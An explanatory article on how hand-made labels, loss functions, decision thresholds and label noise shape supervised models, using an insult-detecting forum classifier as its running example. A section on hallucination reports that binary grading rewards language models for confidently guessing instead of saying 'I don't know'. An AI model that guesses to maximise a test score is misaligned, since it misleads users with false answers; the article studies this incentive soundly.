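# Supervised learning from hand-made labels: what the labelling process does to the trained model

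## How does a model learn from hand-made labels?

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to turn inputs into outputs from examples that include the correct output. To build a spam filter, an email provider collects many messages, has people label each one as spam or not, and adjusts a program until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Some correct outputs are available from routine records, such as a weather service's record of whether it rained. For many tasks, no instrument can measure the correct output, so people have to label the examples by hand.

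The owners of an online forum that bans insults might want software to find comments that break the rule, so that moderators don't have to read everything. Each comment is an *item*, an example that needs an answer. The *label* is the answer that the project records for the item and then treats as correct, here "insult" or "not an insult". A *labeller* is a person who assigns labels. Terms vary, so *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) includes a glossary in which "annotator", "rater" and "observer" all refer to this person.

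The forum's labels are categories, which is the oldest and simplest form. Chatbots depend on two others. A labeller may write an example answer to a user's question, which the chatbot learns to produce, or may read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers from labelling teams for *Data Annotation as Measurement*, which treats all of this as one kind of work with one set of problems. In *What Models Learn from Annotation*, a lecture at Brandeis University, Zhao (2026) describes comparisons as labels in disguise and points out that they record which answer won but not why.

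### Choosing the comments and writing the question

Two research teams have built classifiers very similar to the forum's. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) looked for personal attacks in discussions about Wikipedia articles. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) needed to detect insults on Reddit so that a bot could reply to them.

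Only about 1% of Wikipedia's discussion comments are personal attacks, so a random sample contains few examples of them. Wulczyn and colleagues labelled 37,611 random comments and added 78,126 written by users around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. About 17% of the added comments were attacks. This gives the model plenty of attacks to learn from, though the collection over-represents the sort for which Wikipedia blocks people.

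Somebody also has to decide what each item contains. "Sure you did" can be harmless as a reply to one comment and cutting as a reply to another. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of comments on news sites, has two versions of its question, one showing the comment alone and one that also shows the comment it replies to. Formatting is part of this decision too. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had collected websites' terms of service and could not decide whether to strip out the formatting. Removing it would lose the bold type and font sizes, but keeping it would make the text hard to read.

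The *labelling instrument* comes next. It consists of the question, instructions, answer options and screen layout that labellers get. Hemphill and colleagues told their labellers that an insult attacks a person rather than that person's position. Implied and mild insults counted, but swearing alone did not make a comment an insult. Wulczyn and colleagues asked whether the comment contained "a personal attack or harassment", with separate boxes for attacks on the recipient, attacks on someone else and attacks that the writer was only quoting. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, the question is how toxic a comment is, and the definition of toxic depends partly on how likely the comment is to make someone leave the discussion. A forum could use any of these instruments to train a model and call it an insult detector, even though the definitions differ.

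Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which labellers agreed most. This is a sensible way to find a clear question but a weaker way to find the right one, because people can agree perfectly about something other than what Wikipedia's policy forbids.

### Who answers

All ten of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had wrestled with whom to use: experts, crowdworkers, AI systems or some mixture.

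Both of the insult projects relied on crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks through a website. The pay is often very low. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan woman in Medellín who works for five labelling platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents a task. It also cites the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed such workers from 30 countries and found that labellers are generally aged 18 to 30 and mostly live in low-wage countries. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that underpaid Kenyans still do much of this work, and that a Data Labelers Association in Kenya is fighting back.

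A better-paid tier of labellers has also developed. As chatbots improved, judging their answers in chemistry or mathematics began to require expertise in those subjects, and Dawn found one platform offering experts 30 to 50 US dollars an hour. By August 2026 Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, was paying 30,000 contractors more than four million US dollars a day, an average of over 130 dollars each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who take such jobs include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees working a second shift, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work.

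AI systems now do some of the labelling as well. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), five crowdworkers and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, labelled the same 498 Reddit threads, and the researchers labelled a portion themselves as experts. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees thought that AI labellers made fewer mistakes than people but that the mistakes were harder to explain. If a label is supposed to record which answer people prefer, a machine's choice is the wrong kind of evidence, however sensible it looks. Projects can't always tell whether a person or a machine chose a label, because some crowdworkers use a chatbot to do their tasks without saying so.

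Projects check their labellers' work, whoever the labellers are. Wulczyn and colleagues set a ten-question test, removed anyone who scored below 70%, and mixed further test questions into the real work. The researchers chose the correct answers to those questions, so a careful labeller who reads the rule differently can fail just as a careless one can. Hemphill and colleagues approved a worker's batch when its labels reached 75% agreement. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the platform they used, workers are paid when their work is approved, which gives them some reason to guess what others will answer.

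### From answers to a trained model

Most projects collect several answers per item. Hemphill and colleagues had three labellers for each comment, and Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten. *Aggregation* turns these answers into a single label, usually by majority vote. The label can also be the share of labellers who gave a particular answer, so a comment that seven out of ten labellers call an attack gets the label 0.7. The choice of method affects whose opinion the model reflects.

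The project then splits its labelled items into three sets. With 10,000 comments and the 3:1:1 split that Wulczyn and colleagues used, the forum would put 6,000 in the *training set*, from which the model learns, and 2,000 in the *validation set*, which the data scientist uses to compare versions of the model. The last 2,000 form the *test set*. Nobody uses it until the end, when it gives an estimate of how well the chosen version will do on new comments.

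A *model* is a mathematical function that takes in an item and returns a prediction. Here the item is a comment, and the prediction is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be an insult. The model's *parameters* are the numbers in the function that training can change. In the simplest model Wulczyn and colleagues tried, each word or short string of letters has its own weight, and the model adds up the weights of the strings in a comment to get a score. Training would presumably give "idiot" a large positive weight. Hemphill and colleagues started from BERT, a language model whose millions of parameters had already been set by training on ordinary text, and adjusted it with their 4,000 training comments.

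What drives the adjustment is the *loss*, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the label. The average loss over the training set, which statisticians call the *empirical risk*, is

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ comments, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction when its parameters have the values $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss.

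Suppose the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label, and the training set has three comments. Their labels are 1 (an insult), 0 and 0, and the model currently predicts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. The losses are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, and the average is about 0.14. The third comment contributes almost nine-tenths of the total.

*Gradient descent* is the usual way to bring the average down. The computer works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the average loss, moves every parameter a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times over. In the example the steps would mostly push the third prediction towards 0. If the third comment really was an insult and the labellers missed it, the steps would push exactly the same way. (Other losses weigh the gaps differently, and this affects what the final predictions mean.)

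*Loss*, a history of the idea (Campolo, 2025), contrasts error in machine learning with error in nineteenth-century astronomy. Astronomers understood error as the distance between their measurements and a true value that they did not know. In machine learning, error is the distance between two known values, the model's output and the recorded label. The formula does not account for whether the comment actually broke the forum's rule.

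*Generalisation* is how well a model predicts the labels of items outside its training set. A large enough model could drive its training loss almost to zero by memorising every training comment and still be useless on new ones. The test set is meant to detect this, although its labels come from the same labellers and the same form as all the others.

### From intended target to learned rule

The *intended target* is what the data scientist wants the model to predict, and several steps separate it from the finished model. The project turns the target into a question, labellers answer it, aggregation combines their answers into a recorded label, and training turns the labels into a rule for new comments. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take a similar sequence from the social sciences, which runs from a broad concept to an explicit definition, a measuring instrument and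 finally the measurements. They use it for evaluating AI systems, and Harvey and colleagues apply it to labelling. One attraction of the scheme is that it separates two questions people tend to argue about at once. The first is what should count as an insult, which the forum's members can debate without knowing any machine learning. The second is whether the form captures what they decided.

Someone on a programming forum writes to a stranger, "Nice work, genius. You broke the build again." The moderators would remove this comment, so its intended label is "insult."

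Suppose the forum asks its labellers whether each comment contains abusive language. If every word in a comment is polite, many honest people will answer no, and the label can be wrong even though no labeller made a mistake. Harvey and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for cases where the instructions do not settle the answer, and *impossibility* for cases where the item lacks the information needed to answer. If the labellers cannot tell whether the two programmers are strangers or old friends, rewriting the instructions will not help, and the forum has to show them more of the thread.

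Labellers can disagree for different reasons even when the question is a good one. Suppose three labellers are asked whether a comment insults a person. The first is at the end of a long batch, scans for swear words, finds none and ticks no. The second grew up with this sort of banter, reads the comment carefully and also ticks no. The third ticks yes. The two noes look identical in the data, but a rest or some retraining would change only the first. Harvey and colleagues would class the first no as an error and the second as subjectivity. They warn that managers who treat every disagreement as an error end up rejecting careful work and refusing to pay for it.

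By majority vote the recorded label is "not an insult". The objection of the third labeller disappears, unless the project keeps the individual answers.

A model can learn the wrong rule even when all the labels are right. Suppose the labellers catch every sarcastic insult in the training set, and nearly all of those comments contain the word "genius". A large weight on that word would fit the labels very well, but the model would then flag praise such as "Your fix is genius". The rule can also change after training. In Hemphill and colleagues' finished system, a comment counted as an insult only if BERT classified it as one and a separate hand-written check found an insulting word tied to "you". They had a good reason for this, since a bot that scolds innocent people is worse than one that stays quiet. But their labelling instructions covered attacks on any person, so the system could miss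 an insult about somebody absent even if the labellers and BERT had both classified it as an insult.

Wulczyn and colleagues say that, for their purposes, the model is "an approximation of the crowdsourcing process". Zhao goes further and tells students that meaning and truth enter a supervised model only through its labels. That seems about right for a model that starts from nothing and counts strings of letters. But it is too strong for BERT, which had learned a good deal about how people use words before it was trained on any labelled comments. Only experiments can settle how far this earlier learning lets a model depart from its labellers.

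## What does a model that minimises its loss end up predicting?

We can tell a good deal about a model's predictions from the choice of loss, without knowing how the model works inside. To simplify, suppose the forum has unlimited labelled comments, so that every kind of comment appears many times, with answers from many labellers. Suppose also that the model can give any comment any prediction without affecting its predictions for the others. The average loss is then lowest when the loss on each comment is lowest, so we can work out the best prediction one comment at a time.

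### Cross-entropy and the share of labellers

Data scientists train most classifiers with a loss called *cross-entropy*. If the model gives "insult" the probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$ when the label is "insult" and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is "not an insult". A confident prediction has a loss close to zero when it matches the label and a large loss when it doesn't. With natural logarithms, the loss for $p = 0.99$ is about 0.01 if the label is "insult" and 4.6 if it is "not an insult".

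Take a comment that a share $q$ of labellers call an insult. Its average loss over many labels, and the slope of that average, are

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts $q$. If seven labellers in ten call the comment an insult, predicting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61, predicting 0.9 gives 0.76, and predicting 0.99 gives 1.39. Overstating the labellers' agreement lowers the loss on the seven "insult" labels but raises it by more on the other three.

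The same holds with more than two possible answers. An item's *label distribution* is the share of labellers who give each answer, and cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those shares. Statisticians call a loss *strictly proper* if only the true probabilities minimise it.

A model that reaches this minimum is well *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, 70% of the comments to which it gives 0.7 have the label "insult". A model can be calibrated without getting each comment's label distribution right. If it gave every Wikipedia comment 0.01, the overall share of attacks, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a moderator find the attacks.

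Mistaken labels shift these probabilities, and if the project keeps only majority votes, the model converges on the chance that a majority says "insult".

### Severity scores and three other losses

Suppose the forum asks how severe an insult is, from 1 to 5, and five labellers give one comment the scores 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The model must predict a single number for the comment, and the loss determines which number that is.

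With squared loss, the slope of the total is $2\sum_i (p - y_i)$, where the $y_i$ are the five scores. This is zero when $p$ is their mean, 2.6.

Absolute loss is the distance between the prediction and the label. Raising the prediction slightly from 2 moves it away from three of the scores (1, 1 and 2) and towards two (4 and 5), so the total distance grows. Lowering it from 2 moves it towards two scores and away from three, so the total grows again. The best prediction is therefore the median, 2.

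Zero-one loss is 0 when the prediction matches the label exactly and 1 otherwise, even if the prediction is close. The best prediction is therefore the most common score, which is 1.

| Prediction | Average squared loss | Average absolute loss | Average zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most common) | 5.20 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 (median) | 3.00 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 2.6 (mean) | 2.64 | 1.52 | 1.00 |

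So the same five answers can teach a model that the comment is as mild as possible or that it is middling, depending on the loss. The losses also differ in how much each labeller's answer affects the prediction. If the person who gave a 4 had given a 3, the mean would fall to 2.4 and the other two numbers would not change.

None of the three numbers is enough to show that the labellers split into two camps. Scores of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, for example, also have a mean of 2.6. A forum that cares about the difference can treat each score as a separate answer and train with cross-entropy. The model would then converge on 40% for a score of 1, 20% each for 2, 4 and 5, and nothing for 3. The forum could still calculate the mean, median or most common score from those shares, but it couldn't work out the shares from a mean.

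For yes-or-no labels recorded as 1 and 0, the mean is the share of ones, so squared loss has the same best prediction as cross-entropy and is also strictly proper. Absolute loss is not strictly proper, because its best prediction is the median. The median of seven ones and three zeros is 1, so a model that minimised absolute loss would predict 1 with certainty for a comment that three of ten labellers had marked 0.

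Gradient descent can't minimise zero-one loss, which counts a classifier's mistakes. A tiny change to a parameter hardly ever changes which answers are right, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to move in. The usual practice is to train with cross-entropy and choose an answer from the predicted probabilities afterwards.

### From a probability to a decision

A moderator needs to know whether to look at a comment, and a prediction of 0.3 does not settle that. It depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm, in which the forum flags a harmless comment (a "false positive"). Let $c_{FN}$ be the cost of a miss, in which it leaves an insult alone (a "false negative"). Flagging is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Leaving the comment alone has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is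 cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Suppose a false alarm wastes one minute of a moderator's time, and the forum considers a missed insult as bad as four wasted minutes. The threshold for flagging is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the model gives a comment a 0.3 probability of being an insult, flagging it wastes an expected 0.7 minutes, while leaving it is as bad as wasting an expected 1.2 minutes. The forum should therefore flag the comment even though it is probably harmless.

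The same model could control a bot like that of Hemphill and colleagues, which replies to insults in public. If scolding an innocent person is nine times as bad as letting an insult pass, the threshold for replying rises to 0.9, and the bot should ignore the comment. The model doesn't need to be retrained for this. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the rule picks the more likely answer.

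*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Charles Elkan for the point that it can be best to act as if the less probable answer were true. In its own example, if missing a case of pneumonia does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor should act on any probability of pneumonia above 1%.

The rule relies on good calibration, because a threshold of 0.2 is misplaced if the true probability is 0.05 when the model predicts 0.2. It also treats all misses as equally bad, although a forum would surely rather miss a mild jibe than a vicious one. With more categories, the penalties form a table called a *loss matrix*, with an entry for each way of mistaking one category for another.

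### The Google Photos error

In 2015 Google Photos automatically labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell connects this kind of error with the loss matrix. Designers typically use a uniform matrix, which assigns the same loss to every confusion, so mistaking a person for a gorilla adds no more to the total loss than mistaking one breed of dog for another.

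This is Russell's conjecture, based on what designers typically do. *Book Review*, an Alignment Forum review of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, instead attributes the error to a shortage of Black people in the training data.

Both could be true, since they concern different stages. Too little data makes the probabilities wrong, and the loss matrix determines how the software chooses a label from them. Suppose the model gives a photo of a person a probability of 0.55 for "gorilla" and 0.45 for "person". Under a uniform loss matrix, it should answer "gorilla". If the loss for calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times the loss for the reverse mistake, it should answer "gorilla" only when that label's probability is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. This second matrix would have prevented the error. But if the training data were so poor that the model gave "gorilla" a probability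 of 0.9995, the error would have happened even with the second matrix.

*Book Review* also quotes a 2018 Wired report that Google still had the "gorilla" label switched off. This is equivalent to setting an infinite penalty on one kind of mistake, and it means the software cannot label real gorillas either.

Russell proposes that the machine should assign probabilities to a range of possible loss matrices, instead of using a single one, because it can't be certain how bad each kind of misclassification is. It would label the pictures that are safe to label, answer "don't know" for others, and request feedback from people to refine those probabilities.

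Uncertainty about the loss matrix matters only when the software has some way to avoid a serious mistake, such as answering "don't know" or asking somebody. If it has to give an answer, minimising the expected loss over many possible matrices is the same as using their average.

A forum that removes comments automatically could do the same. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 10 to a wrongful removal, 5 to a missed insult, and 1 to referring a comment to a moderator. If $p$ is the probability that a comment is an insult, leaving it up has the lowest expected penalty when $5p < 1$, or $p < 0.2$. Removing it has the lowest when $10(1-p) < 1$, or $p > 0.9$. Comments in between should go to the moderator. If the forum suspects that the penalty for wrongful removals should be far higher than 10, the upper threshold moves closer to 1 and moderators see more comments.

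Somebody still has to set the penalty for each kind of mistake, or at least a sensible range for it. A photo service with 1,000 labels has 999,000 ways to mistake one for another. Nobody will set these penalties one by one, though a designer could set them in groups, for instance by giving a large penalty to any confusion of a person with an animal. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports a broader argument by Russell, that nobody can list and correctly weight all the goals and exceptions that matter, or even know what the right ones are. He was talking about robots that pursue goals in the world, whereas a loss matrix is much smaller and someone could in principle fill one in. But people often find out how bad a mistake is only after a machine has made it. The harm can also depend on who sees the result, which a matrix of labels doesn't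 record.

### When grading rewards guessing

Chatbots have a similar difficulty answering "don't know". They often produce *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

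They argue that the usual way of grading language models encourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect $p$ points from answering and none from abstaining, so it should always answer, even when it is picking one date out of 365. If two models differ only in that one abstains when uncertain and the other guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score.

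To change this, a test can subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is the forum's threshold again, with $\lambda$ as the cost of a wrong answer and 1 as the cost of passing up a right one. To make abstaining worthwhile below a chosen confidence $t$, set $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ equal to $t$ and solve:

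$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, apparently a slip, since their own formula gives 3.)

Some human exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues would also state the threshold in the instructions for each question. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. Russell's loss matrix has the same problem. They therefore accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold, as long as the model is told what it is. One model can then do best at every threshold by answering when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often will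 do better on some tests, and one that rarely abstains will do better on others.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also argues for including these penalties in the tests that developers already care about, because all the other tests would outweigh a separate one for hallucinations. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

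The arithmetic is indisputable, but how much of the problem it explains is less certain. A test affects a model only if developers train the model on similar grading or use the test's scores to choose between versions. They very likely do at least one of these, given how much attention such scores get. The size of the effect is unknown, though, because Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each kind of grading and compare the results.

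### Limited data, limited models and unfinished training

Real training falls short of the ideal partly because data is limited. Most comments appear in a training set only once, and even with three labels per comment, the share of "insult" labels can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To estimate anything finer, the model has to draw on similar comments. Memorising individual labels makes its estimates worse. If a comment's one recorded label is "insult", raising the predicted probability of "insult" to 1 lowers the training loss, even if three in ten people would have disagreed.

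Some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be inferred from similar examples. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in a large body of text appear exactly once, a language model trained only on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to a method of Alan Turing's, is that if many things have turned up only once in a sample, many more have probably not turned up at all. The result holds even if every statement in the text is true. It assumes that the model is calibrated, and it doesn't apply to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

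A model may also be too simple. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both cases its only input is "out of", so if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

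Cross-entropy still has a definite best answer here, 50% for each word. In general, a limited model converges on the average over all the items it can't tell apart. A model that only counts words would treat "He's right, you're an idiot" and "You're right, he's an idiot" as the same comment. If labellers thought the first an insult to the reader and the second acceptable, the model would give both the same middling probability. A prediction of 0.5 can therefore mean that the labellers were split, or that they agreed completely but the model couldn't distinguish items they had labelled differently.

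Gradient descent also may not reach the lowest training loss. Data scientists stop it early, once the validation loss no longer falls, to limit how much the model memorises.

All this often harms calibration less than accuracy. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a group of comments of which only 70% have the label "insult". Lowering all those predictions to 0.7 would reduce the loss, and the model could do this without learning anything new about the comments. Training tends to find easy improvements of this kind. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument for language models, and the evidence on image classifiers is fairly encouraging too. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) cites a comparison of 180 image classifiers in which the most accurate recent models were also well calibrated. Older deep networks tended to be overconfident, though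 averaging several networks helps. Later training on a different objective can undo calibration. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards some answers over others) and worse calibration after it.

### What happened when economists changed the loss

The forum could account for how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other during training instead of afterwards, by multiplying the loss on comments labelled "insult" by a weight $\beta$ and the loss on the others by $1-\beta$. *CheXNet* (2017), by Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues, weighted the loss in this way for a neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. A little over 1% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", and the weights balanced the two groups, so $\beta$ was about 0.99.

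Weighting changes what the model converges on. If the true probability is $q$, the best prediction under weighted cross-entropy is

$$p = \frac{\beta q}{\beta q + (1-\beta)(1-q)}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.99, an X-ray with a 1% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.5. Flagging every score above 0.5 is then the same as flagging every probability above 1%, which is the threshold the cost rule gives when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In theory, the forum could account for how bad each error is in either the training loss or the decision threshold and make the same decisions.

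In *Calibrating for Class Weights*, Caplin, Martin and Marx tested whether this works in practice. They trained versions of a successor to CheXNet with weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, using 112,120 chest X-rays to which software had assigned the disease labels. The scores matched the actual frequency of the pneumonia label only at 0.5, where the two groups count equally. At the higher weights, the scores were too high by about the amount the formula predicts, and applying the formula in reverse restored calibration.

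So each network's scores suited its loss, given what the network had learned. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, asked whether each network had also learned as much as it could for its own loss. They trained networks with loss weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and used the formula to convert each network's scores into the best scores for the other two losses. If a network had learned optimally for its loss, neither of the other networks' converted scores should have achieved a lower value of that loss.

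The network trained with weight 0.7 had the lowest average on all three losses. On the loss with weight 0.99, it averaged 0.01365, compared with 0.01370 for the network trained on that loss. The difference is less than half a percent, but a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the networks had learned optimally (*p* = 0.0014), meaning that a violation this clear would be very unlikely if they had. The test accounted for chance in which X-rays were in the data. It did not involve retraining the networks many times to measure how much they varied, though each prediction was an average over several networks.

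Caplin and colleagues suggest that the network behaves as if learning had a cost, and as if it took on more of that cost to learn more under some losses than under others. Their data are compatible with this, but the support is thin because the required pattern appeared in only 53% of their resamples.

Later experiments by Autor and colleagues, a team that includes the same three economists, found larger gaps. The networks had to distinguish several diseases, and a chosen disease had 99 times the weight of any other category. The researchers ran weighted training, and ordinary training followed by the formula, five times each. For pneumonia, the average weighted loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with ordinary training, about 7% lower. Ordinary training also gave a lower loss for the other three diseases tested, and a 27% lower loss for recognising cats in everyday images. It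 had a much smaller effect on final decisions. Compared with weighted training, it raised the measure of how useful those decisions were from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and did not change it for two of the other diseases.

Their explanation is that a loss determines both which answer the model should give and how much learning to tell items apart reduces the loss. With a 99-to-1 weight and two categories, an X-ray with a 30% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.977, and one with a 60% chance should get 0.993. Learning to tell these two patients apart hardly changes their scores, so it reduces the loss very little.

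A more ordinary possibility is that heavy weights make training noisier by making it depend on a few rare examples. Autor and colleagues consider a similar statistical explanation and reject it because ordinary training without the formula did worse than weighted training. That isn't convincing, because uncorrected scores are fitted to a different target and would do badly on the weighted loss whether or not noise was the cause.

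Whichever explanation is right, the forum would do well to train with plain cross-entropy and weight the two kinds of error afterwards. The gain in accuracy may be tiny, since its classifier has only two answers, like the one where the gap was under half a percent. But the moderators' queue and the bot could then share one model, and the forum could change the weight it gives false alarms without retraining.

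## What do random labelling mistakes do to the model?

Suppose one of the forum's labellers means to tick "insult" but ticks the box next to it. This is a *random labelling error*, meaning that nobody could have predicted it from the comment. Random errors are the easiest kind to deal with because they contain no pattern for a model to learn. They still shift the model's predictions, by an amount that depends on two numbers.

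### Flip rates and the threshold

Let $r_0$ be the chance that a labeller records "insult" when the correct label is "not an insult", and $r_1$ the chance of the reverse mistake. These are the *flip rates*. For now, we assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the comment's correct label.

Let $q$ be the probability that a comment's correct label is "insult". It can be a number such as 0.6, because labellers can disagree about some comments even when they make no mistakes. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) also separates this uncertainty from the extra uncertainty that the labelling process adds, and uses the word "noise" only for the second kind.

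A recorded "insult" can come about in two ways. Either the correct label is "insult" and the labeller records it properly, which has probability $q(1-r_1)$, or the correct label is "not an insult" and the labeller flips it, which has probability $(1-q)\,r_0$. The total is

$$\tilde q = q(1-r_1) + (1-q)\,r_0 = r_0 + (1-r_0-r_1)\,q$$

A model trained with cross-entropy converges on this share of recorded labels, $\tilde q$, instead of $q$.

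If both flip rates equal $r$, a little rearranging gives

$$\tilde q - \tfrac12 = (1-2r)\left(q - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as $r$ is below one half, $\tilde q$ and $q$ are on the same side of one half. A forum that flags every comment that is more likely than not to be an insult would therefore make the same decisions as with perfect labels, even if a fifth of its labels were wrong.

Unequal rates do change the decisions. Hurried labellers probably overlook more insults than they invent, so $r_0$ might be 0.05 and $r_1$ might be 0.30. The prediction is then $0.05 + 0.65q$, which exceeds one half only when $q$ exceeds 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. A comment with a 60% chance of being an insult gets a prediction of 0.44, so the forum takes no action.

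| True probability of "insult" | Prediction if both rates are 0.20 | Prediction if $r_0$ = 0.05, $r_1$ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.635 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Equal flip rates are harmless only for a threshold of one half. If the forum uses the lower threshold of 0.2 for its moderators' queue and both flip rates are 0.2, every comment with any chance of being an insult gets a prediction above the threshold, so the forum would flag nearly everything. With the unequal rates, no prediction can exceed 0.70, so a bot that scolds users only when the prediction reaches 0.9 would never scold anyone.

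The comments stay in the same order in both cases, because $\tilde q$ always rises with $q$ when $r_0 + r_1$ is below 1. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) concludes that a model can learn its scores directly from the flawed labels, and that the only difficulty is choosing the threshold. Moderators who work down a queue from the highest score would review the comments in the same order as before.

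This holds even when most of the "attack" labels are wrong. Of 10,000 random Wikipedia comments, about 100 are personal attacks. At the unequal rates, labellers would catch 70 of them and wrongly mark 495 harmless comments as attacks, so 88% of the "attack" labels would be mistakes. With enough data, the model would still give a clear attack a score of 0.70 and a clearly harmless comment a score of 0.05. But the project would need a little over twice as many labels to estimate a true probability near one half as precisely as it could with perfect labels.

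### Correcting for the flips

If the forum knows its flip rates, it can move the threshold. The table gives 0.375 for a true probability of one half, so 0.375 becomes the new threshold. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) uses the same threshold in general form, $\tfrac12(1 + r_0 - r_1)$, and estimates the rates from the model's most extreme predictions. If some comments are certainly insults and others certainly aren't, the highest prediction should be $1 - r_1$ and the lowest $r_0$.

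Extreme predictions are an unreliable basis for estimating flip rates. A model that has memorised its training labels gives predictions near 0 and 1, which would suggest that the labels contain no mistakes. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017) acknowledges that there is no known way to estimate flip rates perfectly when the predicted probabilities are imperfect, as they always are in practice.

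Another option is to have an expert check a sample. Gala's lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, cite a study in which a dermatologist checked 504 labelled images of skin conditions. The dermatologist considered 3.4% wrongly labelled and another 19.2% only "potentially diagnostic", meaning that the label might be right but further tests were needed to tell. The error rate was about 3% or much higher, depending on how one counts these uncertain labels.

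With more than two categories, the flip rates form a *noise transition matrix*. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that an item whose correct label is $i$ ends up with the recorded label $j$. For the forum, with "not an insult" first, it is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.30 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix}$$

*Forward correction* is one of two ways to use this matrix during training. The training procedure converts the model's estimate of the true probability $q$ to $0.05 + 0.65q$ before comparing it with the recorded label. The converted number converges on the share of recorded labels that are positive, so the model's estimate converges on the true probability.

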